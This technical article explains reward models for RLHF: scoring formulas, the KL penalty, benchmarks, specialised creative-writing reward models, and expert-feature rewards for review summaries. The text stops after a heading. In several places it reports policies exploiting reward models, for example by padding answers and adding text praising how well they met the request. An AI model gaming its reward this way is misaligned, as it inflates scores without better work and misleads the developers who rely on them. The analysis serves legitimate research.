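# Domain knowledge in reward models for RLHF: when specialised models beat general ones

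## What does a reward model do, and what makes one specialised?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. It suits tasks where people can tell a good answer from a poor one but can't write a formula for the difference. The method depends on a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is usually an adapted language model. Its scores replace human judgements during training because the language model produces far more answers than people could read. A general reward model learns from preferences over many everyday tasks, and developers use it on any prompt. A specialised reward model also uses data, features, criteria or facts from one field, such as medicine, finance, translation or fiction.

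### From human comparisons to a trained model

Researchers had worked out the main steps by 2019, when labellers for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* picked the best of four responses. The best-known version is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. As a starting point, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors. It then sampled between four and nine answers to each prompt and had the contractors rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled), and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model learned from these pairs. Finally, the policy (the language model being trained) answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers,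 and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The labels were noisy, and two contractors agreed on the better response in a pair only 72.6% of the time. The reward model matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied its training data and 69.6% of those made by other labellers, so it predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would.

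A preference label is also only relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be right, only better than the alternative. If two answers both give the wrong dose of a drug, the labeller still picks one, and a labeller who cannot spot the wrong dose will probably pick the one that reads better.

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another at σ(d), where d is the difference between their scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model r then learns by minimising, over all pairs,

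loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Each training step pushes the two scores apart with a force of one minus the probability, so the misordered pair gets a push of 0.69 and the correctly ordered pair only 0.31. Once the gap reaches 3 the loss is 0.05 and there is little push left.

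The formula uses only the differences between scores. Lambert notes that adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean "correct" or "safe". The formula also omits the labeller's reasons, so accuracy, tone, length and anything else that led people to choose an answer are combined in one score.

A policy that simply chased this number would soon leave the kind of text on which the number means anything. Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden changes of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The usual remedy, still the most popular one in 2026, is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy trains on

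r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 1,000 times likelier than the starting model to write some answer, the logarithm is 6.9, and with β at 0.05 the answer loses 0.35 from its score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

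The ideal policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. RLHF therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already have written, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. At β = 0.5, an answer that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 7 in relative probability. At β = 0.05, the factor is nearly half a billion, though real training runs stop well short of the ideal. With a weak penalty, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the reward model, including its mistakes. Even a stronger penalty does not rule out overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

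### Kinds of reward model, and a way to use one without training

The standard design is a scalar reward model, which is a language model with a small layer added on top of its final internal state to output a single number. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) favour generative models because readers can inspect the reasons and the models handle unfamiliar data better. Lambert observes that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model tests.

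*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the subject of the questions matters as much as the design of the reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1 on the benchmark, while Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5. On the mathematics questions alone, Gemini led by 89.8 to 77.6, presumably because being able to solve a problem helps a judge mark the answer.

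Reward models also differ in how much of an answer each score covers. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and a process reward model scores every step. Outcome models are easier to train, but as Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, they reward right answers that the policy reached by wrong reasoning. Scoring each step catches this but needs many more labels. Some researchers avoid labelling by hand by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how many end in the correct answer. This method requires a known correct answer, so it is not much help with a legal opinion or a short story. Yet steps can matter a great deal in such fields. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) gives the example of a medication decision whose soundness depends on whether someone first checked the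 patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the developer shows the user the one with the highest score. The answers that reach users still drift from the model's normal output, and they drift further as N grows. Researchers commonly put this drift, measured as KL divergence, at log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can greatly overestimate the drift. In one worked example, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.

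*BOND* (2024) proves that best-of-N gives the same distribution of answers as RLHF with a KL penalty, provided the reward is a particular function of each answer's rank among the starting model's answers, with N setting the strength of the penalty. Because best-of-N uses only the ranking, a reward model that orders answers well but spaces its scores badly does no harm there, whereas in PPO the spacing directly affects training.

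### What benchmark accuracy measures

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers. The first widely used test, RewardBench, offered two answers per prompt, so guessing scored 50%. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one acceptable answer and three worse ones, and guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions ("answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

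Such accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked. The score predicted PPO results much less well. Across 17 training runs, very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Even with a high-scoring reward model, the policy often failed to improve when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from prompts unlike those in the PPO run.

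Other papers also find that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *R-Align* (2026) describes two generative reward models with similar benchmark scores, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more than the model's RewardBench score. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly produced longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable. One reason benchmark scores can mislead is that accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some misorderings are harmless to training or even useful. Weighting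 errors by the harm they do usually made the measure match training results more closely, though the correlation could still be weak.

The test questions are a further difficulty for anyone choosing a reward model for a specialist field. RewardBench 2 has no section for medicine, finance or literature. Its on-topic section includes writing requests, but the wrong answers miss the point of the request, so a reward model can pass without being able to tell fine prose from competent prose. The factual section includes an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, which probably excludes many of the points on which a specialist would correct them both. A high general score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model suits a particular field. Accuracy on pairs labelled by experts in that field is better evidence, and the quality of the policy after training is better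 still.

### Where a program can do the checking

In much of mathematics and programming, developers can do without a learned reward model. An automatic checker compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a fixed reward if the result is correct and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained this way on reasoning tasks, without learned reward models because DeepSeek had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. However, Pan and colleagues explain that early in training the policy seldom gets a hard problem fully right, so an all-or-nothing reward carries almost no information.

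DeepSeek still used learned rewards for some tasks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used rules wherever they could validate an answer and a learned reward model for work such as creative writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the final training stage of DeepSeek-R1 brought back learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, holds that checkers fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify correctness. One such task is searching a bank's documents. The quality of a reworded query depends on regulatory nuance and the bank's own vocabulary, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that only a subject expert can judge it, and then only as a matter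 of degree. Medicine is partly checkable. Exam questions have answer keys, but a policy can match the key and still skip the checks that a careful doctor would make first. A learned reward model's knowledge of the field matters most in fields like these, where the model has no substitute.

### What a general reward model may lack

A general reward model may fall short in a specialist field because it lacks the field's facts. A model with no information about a drug interaction cannot mark down an answer that overlooks it. Preference pairs are a slow way to teach these facts, since each pair records only which answer was preferred. Much of what a reward model can recognise comes from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong in mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size on mathematics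 questions. They found no clear pattern from the choice of preference data.

A general reward model may contain a field's facts but lack its standards for weighing one quality against another. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism in medicine, where accuracy, safety, compliance and empathy all matter and their weights depend on the situation, while a typical general model returns one number. The criticism is slightly overstated, because one number can combine the four qualities well if the people who labelled the pairs weighed them well. The problem is that ordinary labellers weigh them by everyday standards. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality, in writing or elsewhere.

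A general reward model may also have been trained on little of the field's kind of text. Clinical notes, prospectuses and whole chapters of a novel differ from the chat exchanges that fill general preference sets, and even on familiar material, small changes in wording can shift a reward model's scores sharply. The PPO runs that went wrong when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts show how damaging a mismatch can be, even when all the prompts are general-purpose.

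Developers can add domain knowledge to a reward model in several ways. They can ask experts to name a few measurable features of a good answer and let the reward model learn how much weight to give each. They can pay professionals to label preference pairs, which supplies both the field's standards and samples of its text. Experts can also write the standards as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model uses to check each answer. If a language model has already been trained on the field's text, developers can merge its weights with those of a general reward model without collecting new labels. Or they can retrieve relevant documents during scoring so that the reward model can consult the facts.

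## Do specialised reward models judge creative writing better than general ones?

Creative writing is hard for reward models to judge because no program can check a story and readers, including experts, disagree about which of two is better. Four research groups have trained reward models on writing, and each group's model beat the strongest general judge in its comparison by five to nine percentage points. However, these margins all come from test items much like the model's training data, and there is less evidence that the models would recognise good writing elsewhere.

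### How general models score

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 general reward models on chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, they had language models write four answers in different styles, varying the formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. In one item about armed robbery, a terse and highly formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model has to give the highest score to the answer that suits the prompt.

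The best scalar model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly on chat, 73.2% on safety, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning, where guessing gives 50%. It picked the right answer from all four 56.1% of the time on chat and 45.2% on writing. Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning was even harder than writing probably because correct proofs and programs leave little room for differences of style. Generative models did worst on writing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, prompted to act as a verifier, scored 65.7% on reasoning but 62.4% on writing, where the answers are longest.

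These figures measure how well reward models judge whether an answer fits a requested style, so a model could do well on RMGAP without being able to tell which of two ghost stories is better. Language models also wrote all the answers.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures writing quality with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs in which both texts are free of obvious errors and one is better written. Two creative-writing teachers drafted tasks in 51 genres, from poems to marketing emails, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task. Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative enough to publish). A pair went into the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores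 differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. Two thirds of the pairs are in English and the rest are in Chinese.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on creative writing comparisons with objective errors removed, barely better than guessing. Such models reach 95% on RewardBench, and Ying and colleagues conclude from this gap that current RLHF methods mainly train reward models to detect objective errors.

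The average needs some caution because one of the four models, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, and its English scores match those of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model to the decimal in seven of the eight genre groups, which looks like a copying mistake. The best of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, ordered 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs correctly, far more than chance would explain. The length matching is also loose. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A model that favoured longer texts may have scored higher as a result, so even the low scores may be too high. Still, no scalar model came near the accuracy that such models reach on general benchmarks.

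The generative reward model RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones. Two other RM-R1 models, which also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. But models of the same design differ by as much as 25 points on the same English pairs, so something else must matter too. Fourteen prompted language models, several of them built to reason at length, averaged 53.9%. RM-R1 is a general family with no special training in writing, so its best score shows that a general model can judge creative writing.

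The paper also reports large differences between genres. AceMath-7B, for instance, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. However, nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has about 11 pairs, so one pair changes a score by about nine points. These differences are therefore weak evidence of how well any model judges poetry.

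### Four reward models trained on writing

The largest public source of human judgements on fiction is probably Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users post stories in response to prompts and other users vote on them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. Vote counts can mislead because early posts have longer to collect votes, so the team kept a pair only if the winning story was posted later, both stories had at least 10 votes, and the gap in votes was at least 25%. Winners were also longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team discarded pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The filtering helped, as a small reward model levelled off at lower accuracy when trained on less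 carefully filtered sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs.

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model on the same Reddit pairs and 6,000 examples of Chinese greetings. The model first writes criteria for the prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story or warmth for a greetings card, and then picks the better of two texts.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a scalar reward model on about 200,000 of the company's own preference pairs. They call it a writing model, but only 30,000 of the pairs concern writing. They tested it on two in-house Chinese sets. One has 1,036 items covering essays, workplace copy and literary work, and the other has 831 items covering text messages, social-media posts and the like.

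Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, relied much less on human labels. They trained their model, StoryReward, on roughly 100,000 pairs of stories. About 6,000 pairs used readership figures from Douban, a Chinese literary site. In another 30,000, the preferred story was written by a human and the rejected one was a version that a language model had made worse, for example by changing the ending. About 10,000 pairs compared a continuation by a language model that had seen the human original with one by a model that had not. In most of the remaining pairs, language models judged other models' stories. For testing, they built StoryRMB, a set of 1,133 items, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones.

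| Source | Test set, with the score from guessing | Specialised model | Best general reward model tested | Best prompted language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Newer Reddit stories (50%) | 78% | none | 73.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Wei and colleagues | The same Reddit stories (50%) | 80.7% | none | 73.1% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Jia and colleagues | Creative writing, in-house (50%) | 64.7% | 56.6% | 53.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
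| Jia and colleagues | Everyday writing, in-house (50%) | 62.8% | 56.3% | 46.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Xia and colleagues | StoryRMB (25%) | 75.0% | 49.7% | 66.3% (GPT-4o) |

The Alibaba model judged creative writing better but scored only slightly lower on RewardBench, with 92.9% against 95.1% for the best general model in the comparison. A developer would hardly notice the difference on everyday prompts.

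General scalar models did poorly on every test of quality. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench, but 56.4% and 56.3% on Alibaba's two sets and 32.7% on StoryRMB. Another general model scored 14.9% on StoryRMB, well below chance. Xia and colleagues attribute such results to the models' tendency to rate machine-written stories above human ones, which lowers accuracy on a test where humans wrote many of the preferred stories.

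Comparing a specialised model with its base before training shows more directly what the writing data added. StoryReward's base, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 53.5% on StoryRMB before training and 75.0% after. The same data raised a Llama model of similar size from 24.3% to 61.4%, a larger gain, but that model still scored below GPT-4o. Specialised data can therefore add 20 points or more without lifting a weak base above a strong general model.

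Written reasoning gave mixed results here too. Fein and colleagues found that training a generative model to write an explanation before choosing lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%, but Wei and colleagues reached 80.7% on the same test with a model that writes out criteria first.

### Knowledge of writing, or one audience's taste?

A reward model can score well on Reddit stories because it has learned what makes a story good or because it has learned what Reddit users vote for. Either explanation would fit the same margin on a Reddit test set, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

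Jia and colleagues trained Alibaba's second reward model, a generative one, only on writing pairs. It scored 57.5% and 54.8% on the two in-house sets, about the same as the general models. The model trained on all 200,000 pairs, most of them not about writing, scored clearly higher than the others. Apart from a minority of writing prompts, its training data had only the company in common with the test sets, which suggests that familiarity with Alibaba's own preference data accounts for much of the gain. The comparison is not well controlled, because the writing-only model had about 10,000 pairs after filtering and its training was stopped early when it became too slow. Language is a less likely explanation for the gain, since the general models scored above 90% on a Chinese version of RewardBench.

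Reddit voters also have recognisable tastes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, surprising humour or clever wordplay. They also cite research showing that people vote partly for social reasons, and surveys finding that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-class. A quiet story with no punchline may be at a disadvantage on Reddit, even if it is well written.

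The smallest models in *UniCreative* point the same way. A Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 47.7% on the Reddit pairs before training, no better than guessing. After training it scored 72.8%, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a vastly more capable model. Literary judgement is unlikely to fit in so small a model, so the votes probably follow some fairly simple patterns that training can pick up. (The paper describes these scores as agreement with other companies' language models. But its figures for Claude, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek are the same as those Fein and colleagues give for agreement with Reddit votes, so votes are almost certainly what it measured.)

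StoryReward may have learned to recognise human authorship rather than quality. The preferred story is human-written in 509 of StoryRMB's 1,133 items, as it is in about 30,000 training pairs. The test is not entirely circular, because annotators checked whether the human story was the best of the four, and Xia and colleagues dropped 91 items where the best story was uncertain. But the model does seem to use at least one surface cue. Human prose tends to mix very short and very long sentences, and the stories StoryReward chose scored about 12% higher on a statistical measure of this variation than the correct answers did. The excess was slightly larger where the model chose wrongly.

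Xia and colleagues had earlier run into a cruder form of the problem when they trained on original human stories paired directly with machine-written ones. Accuracy on StoryRMB fell below 30%, apparently because the model could tell the two apart by surface features and learned little about quality. They designed the guided continuations to avoid this.

They also replaced each type of training pair in turn with pairs that ranked a larger model's story above a smaller model's. StoryReward's score fell by 1.1 points when they replaced the pairs based on Douban readership, and by 5.1 when they replaced the spoiled rewrites. The comparison is uneven because there were five times as many rewrites, but it suggests that StoryReward benefited more from examples of damaged stories than from records of what readers liked. Damage to a plot or a character's motives is closer to a general standard of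 craft than a vote count is, so this is some evidence that StoryReward learned something about stories.

The distinction matters when the people who supplied the labels are not the people who will read the stories. Otherwise, a developer may not mind it. A company that wants stories its own users will enjoy has good reason to train on those users' preferences, even if a literary editor would choose differently.

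### Other test sets and newer general models

If a specialised reward model has learned about writing in general, it should keep its advantage on stories from another source. WQRM, an earlier reward model for writing quality built by another team, scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, where guessing gives 25%, so its training on writing did not help it judge this kind of writing.

StoryReward did better on prompts from another benchmark, EQ-Bench's creative-writing test. Xia and colleagues generated 16 stories for each prompt and had several reward models choose among them. A language model then scored the chosen stories, giving StoryReward's choices an average of 2.72 and those of general models averages of 2.24 to 2.36. On StoryRMB, this evaluator had agreed with the labels 94% of the time when all the stories were machine-written, but only 54% of the time when one was human-written. All the stories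 in this experiment were machine-written, so the result is reasonable evidence, though it doesn't directly measure what readers would think.

Fein and colleagues checked the Reddit-trained reward model's judgments against those of human readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst of each batch. Crowd workers in the US and UK then compared the two selected stories. They preferred the one the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this setting, so the specialised model kept an advantage on machine-written stories. The advantage was small, given that readers were comparing the model's highest- and lowest-rated stories out of 64.

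None of the three papers tests the *LitBench*, *Writing-Zero* and *StoryAlign* models on one another's test sets. Without that experiment, we cannot tell from the margins in the table which kind of training data a model learns the most about writing from.

Newer general models could also have overtaken the specialised ones. The strongest general judges in these comparisons, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024 and 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable. More capable models have not always done better at this task, though. On the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% at its high reasoning setting, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without extended reasoning, scored 68.7%. Someone would need to test the current models to find out whether the gap on Reddit stories or StoryRMB has closed.

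The distinction between specialised and general reward models is becoming less clear. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes Reddit pairs from *LitBench* in a mix of 60,000 pairs that also covers code, mathematics, safety and general assistance. Its training method, which uses critiques written by people, beat the baselines on all seven benchmarks tested, including *LitBench* and a second writing test. Developers can therefore add specialist data to a general reward model without giving up other fields, which makes training on a single field harder to justify.

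### Do the policies write better?

Higher accuracy is only useful if it leads to better writing. The most favourable evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, where the reward model chooses among finished stories. Xia and colleagues generated 16 stories for each of about 100 premises with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and human annotators ranked all 16. StoryReward's choice ranked below a rival reward model's choice in fewer than 30% of cases. Because a language model wrote every story, StoryReward could not have been picking out human prose. However, it lagged on the StoryRMB items where all four stories were machine-written. It can evidently pick better stories than its rivals do from a batch of 16, but Xia and colleagues suggest that it has difficulty picking the very best of several good and similar ones.

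Training a policy on the reward is more demanding, because the policy adapts to whatever the reward model favours. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against their reward model and raised its score on WritingBench, a public writing test, from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100. However, a language model did the scoring, and they report no human comparison of the results.

Jia and colleagues took an in-house model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned and trained it further against their writing-only generative reward model. On 166 prompts, human judges preferred the new policy's answer 47 times and the starting model's 13 times, with 106 ties. Training on a specialised reward therefore improved the writing in the judges' view, although they saw no difference on most prompts. They also preferred the new policy to one trained with the scalar reward model by 28 to 18, with 120 ties,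 but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Neither comparison shows whether specialised reward models beat general ones, because both reward models came from Alibaba's own preference data. A direct test would train the same policy once with a writing reward model and once with a general one, then have readers judge the results. None of the four groups that built specialised models ran this test.

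The *Writing-Zero* results also show that a reward model's accuracy can fail to predict its value in training. The scalar reward model was seven or eight points more accurate than the generative one on both in-house test sets. Yet when Jia and colleagues used it to train a raw base model, some of the policy's answers turned into gibberish early on. By the end, its answers were 45% longer on average than those of the policy trained with the generative model, and they contained seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. The scalar-trained policy nevertheless scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison. A separate reward model, which Alibaba had trained on human ratings of answers to its own test prompts, scored it well below the other policy, at 2.83 against 3.84. The two training runs also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms,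 so the scalar reward may not be the only cause of these problems.

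## Can a few expert-chosen features replace a large preference dataset?

Reward models for creative writing have been trained on tens of thousands of labelled pairs, and in one case on 200,000. Few specialist fields can supply so many. A bank or hospital that wants a reward model for one kind of document may get only a few hundred judgements from its own experts. One solution is for experts to name the qualities of a good answer and for a language model to score each quality. The preference pairs are then needed only to set the weight of each quality.

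Several groups have built reward models from a few expert-chosen features, and these models work well with little labelled data. However, most of the benefit seems to come from the features and the language model that scores them, and less from the weights fitted to the labels.

### Why a few pairs might be enough

Suppose that only two features matter in a summary of customer reviews. One is accuracy, meaning that the reviews support what the summary states. The other is coverage, meaning how much of the reviews' content the summary includes. A language model scores both from 0 to 5, and the reward is

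r = a × accuracy + c × coverage

so the preference pairs only have to teach the two weights, a and c.

Summary A scores 4 for accuracy and 3 for coverage, while summary B scores 3 and 5. If an expert prefers A, one point of accuracy must be worth more than two points of coverage. In another pair, summary C scores 4 and 1, and summary D scores 3 and 5. If the expert prefers D, one point of accuracy must be worth less than four points of coverage. Together, these two judgements put the weight on accuracy at between two and four times the weight on coverage.

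If the fit gives a = 0.9 and c = 0.3, A scores 4.5 and B scores 4.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that an expert prefers A is then σ(0.3), or 57%. A plain average of the two features would have put B ahead, by 4.0 to 3.5.

Real experts contradict one another, so fitting their labels takes more pairs to average out the noise. An ordinary scalar reward model is harder to fit because its input is the raw text. The label on the first pair doesn't show whether A won because it was accurate, because it was shorter or because it opened with the product's name, and ruling out the wrong explanations takes many more pairs. But the language model it is built on already contains a good deal of information about accuracy and style, so the difference in the number of pairs needed is probably smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

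### A reward model for product-review summaries

Nath, Siledar and colleagues from IIT Bombay and the Indian online retailer Flipkart tried this approach in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024). They applied it to opinion summarisation, which condenses many customer reviews of a product into one paragraph. They note that preference datasets typically hold from 20,000 to more than 200,000 pairs, and that collecting that many for every task with its own standards is impractical.

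Several discussions with experts from an e-commerce platform produced a list of seven features. Mistral-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, followed detailed written instructions to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each feature. The table gives the average scores for the summaries that annotators preferred and for those they rejected.

| Feature | What a high score means | Preferred | Rejected |
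|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect coverage | The summary mentions every aspect of the product that reviewers discussed | 3.69 | 2.84 |
| Opinion faithfulness | It reports their opinions correctly | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| Opinion coverage | It includes all their opinions | 3.92 | 3.22 |
| Conciseness | It is complete, with nothing to cut | 4.05 | 3.44 |
| Relevance | It keeps to the product | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Hallucination | It invents nothing | 3.99 | 2.79 |
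| Language correctness | It is grammatical | 4.50 | 3.32 |

Three annotators provided the preferences by comparing 940 pairs of summaries. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.63. Nath and colleagues call the annotators domain experts, but all three were language-processing researchers who had published on opinion summarisation. Their labels therefore reflect what summarisation specialists value, and shoppers might choose differently.

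The reward model was a small feed-forward neural network that took the seven scores as input and returned one number. Unlike a weighted sum, such a network can let features interact, so that wide coverage might count for little in a summary full of inventions. The team trained it with the usual pairwise loss. (The loss as printed has the two summaries swapped, so minimising it would teach the network to favour the rejected one. This is almost certainly a slip in the write-up, since the trained policy did well on the features that annotators favoured.)

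The team used BART-Large, an older and much smaller language model than Mistral-7B, as the policy. Larger models already summarised reviews so well that the team could not have attributed an improvement to the reward model. To create training data, Mistral-7B wrote about 185,000 summaries, some deliberately bad, for about 20,800 products. Scoring seven features for every new summary during training would have taken too much computation, so the policy learned from these stored summaries, which Mistral had scored in advance. The reward model therefore never scored a summary that the policy had adapted to raise its score, and the study cannot show how well the seven features would resist reward hacking.

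### Where the improvement came from

The main automatic measure was ROUGE-L, which compares a summary with a human-written reference by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. On the AMAZON-R benchmark, which covers 32 products, the best earlier system scored 14.69. BART-Large scored 18.07 after supervised training on the new summaries, without any reward. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 18.81 when the reward was a plain average of the seven features, and to 19.23 when the reward used learned weights.

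The final system beat the earlier best by 4.54 points. About three quarters of that gain, 3.38 points, came from the new supervised data. Rewarding the features without any preference labels added 0.74, and the 940 labels added the last 0.42. Nath and colleagues give no margin of error for that last, small difference.

Results on other benchmarks were similar. The team also trained a reward model without human labels, using pairs that ranked Mistral's good summaries above its deliberately bad ones. On AMAZON-R, it led to a score of 18.61, a little below the plain average. On OPOSUM-R, it led to a score of 22.23, compared with 22.02 for the reward model trained on human preferences.

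Three more summarisation researchers ranked the systems' summaries of the 32 products. They preferred the final system to one of the best earlier systems 68% of the time and ranked it lower 25% of the time. They also preferred it to the benchmark's original reference summaries, by 59% to 28%. It beat the policy trained on the plain average in 46% of comparisons and lost in 31%, which is roughly 15 wins to 10 losses on 32 products and could easily be chance. GPT-4 found almost no difference between those two policies on the same products (46% to 44%). It clearly favoured the one with learned weights on 147 Flipkart products, by 54% to 30%, so the labels probably helped somewhat.

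The policy trained with learned weights probably scored only slightly better on hallucination than the one trained on the plain average. The paper's main results give scores of 4.07 and 3.09, but the fuller results in the appendix give the second as 3.99, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so 3.09 is probably a misprint. Mistral-7B also produced these scores, so any mistakes it makes about hallucination affect both the reward and the evaluation.

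Nath and colleagues say that their method needs 21 times fewer labels. The figure comes from comparing their 940 pairs with the smallest public preference dataset, which has about 20,000 pairs and concerns a different task. They did not train an ordinary reward model on review summaries because, they say, it would need a huge preference dataset. Nobody has measured how many labels the features save on this task.

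The closest comparison in the paper uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With the same 940 pairs, DPO scored 15.03, well below supervised training alone. Its summaries of the Amazon products averaged 139 words, against 82 for the final system. Annotators had tended to prefer the longer summary in a pair, so DPO may have mainly taught the model to write longer summaries. This fits the argument that, with few labels, raw text allows too many possible explanations for the annotators' preferences, but a failed DPO run is weak evidence about how an ordinary reward model would have performed.

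The small network makes it easy to check what the reward model learned. The team slightly raised and lowered each feature while holding the others fixed, and found that changes to the hallucination feature affected the reward most. The annotators had also named hallucination as their main reason for rejecting a summary.

### The same labels with and without features

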